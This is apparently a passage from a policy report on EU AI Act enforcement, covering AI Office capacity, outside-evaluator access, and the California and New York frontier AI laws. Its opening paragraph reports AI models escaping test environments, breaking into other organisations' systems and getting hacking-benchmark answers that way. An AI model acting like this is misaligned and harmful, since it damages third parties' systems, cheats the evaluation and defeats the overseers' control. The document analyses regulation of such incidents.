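The Commission next asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details about models that had escaped from their test environments. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to find the answers to a hacking benchmark. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and that its request covered external evaluations and the monitoring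 of use, among other things.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company had received two requests by then, and that the Commission received their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced an infringement finding or a fine.

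The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so some experts think it doesn't cover the escapes. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if an escaped model affected the EU market. A company that refused access couldn't use the research exemption as a defence, because Measure 3.5 covers only models already on the market.

The planned proceedings could still lead the Commission to examine evaluators' access, since it has asked both companies about external evaluation. A quick result seems unlikely. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year. According to Bloomberg, the investigations could also increase tension with the United States, where President Trump accuses the Union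 of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Whether the AI Office has enough capacity

The Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, took these figures from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that another 38 people would join the Office to monitor AI companies.

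Forty people is a small number for this work. There are about ten developers of the most advanced models, and every signatory must assess four risks, so the unit would have one person for each risk at each company if its staff did nothing else. But the Office also has to read Model Reports, investigate incidents and supervise some AI systems. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 newcomers joined the safety unit, it would have about half that number.

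Checking a claim of similar safety also takes expertise in statistics and elicitation. The scientific panel can help, and the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until these environments are ready, the Commission will have trouble using its right to request a model's weights, because it would need somewhere safe to run them.

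More staff wouldn't solve every problem. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office still depends partly on companies' own criteria for what counts as "safe", what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies' choices visible without dictating them. For the exception, it could show which margin a company had chosen and which benchmarks it had left out. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. This would give the Office a more continuous view but require even more qualified people.

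The Office is short of staff, so it has a practical reason to insist on Measure 3.5. Thirty outside groups can look for faults in more models than its safety unit could, and the Office can then run its own evaluations where the groups' findings conflict with a company's claims. For this to work, the Office needs to hear from evaluators whom companies have turned away, so a complaint channel for them would be an inexpensive improvement.

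### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its safeguards work. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much third-party evaluators were involved.

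A company can meet the second requirement by stating that no outsiders were involved. SB 53 doesn't entitle evaluators to a helpful-only version, reasoning traces or even an account. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. The audits would have checked whether a developer followed its own framework, which is different from letting several groups test a model independently.

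Disclosure puts some pressure on companies, because customers and journalists can compare a company that names four evaluators with one that names none. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its published framework. If a developer promised in its framework to have every major model tested by outsiders and then skipped the testing, the attorney general could act directly. The European Commission would first have to connect a broken promise under the Code to a duty in the AI Act.

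A company that copied its commitments under Measure 3.5 into its Californian framework might therefore make them easier to enforce in California than in the Union. This would work only for catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most harmful manipulation would fall outside that definition. The company could also weaken the commitments later, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. Evaluators can't bring a case themselves, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company with revenue in the billions.

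New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published frameworks and disclosures and gives outside evaluators no right of access. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

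California's September 2026 laws on verification organisations and a registry may help a company or regulator find a competent evaluator, but registration doesn't by itself oblige any developer to give evaluators access to its models. At the federal level, CAISI's testing depends on agreements with the companies. An evaluator refused access in the European Union would have no stronger claim under California, New York or US federal law.
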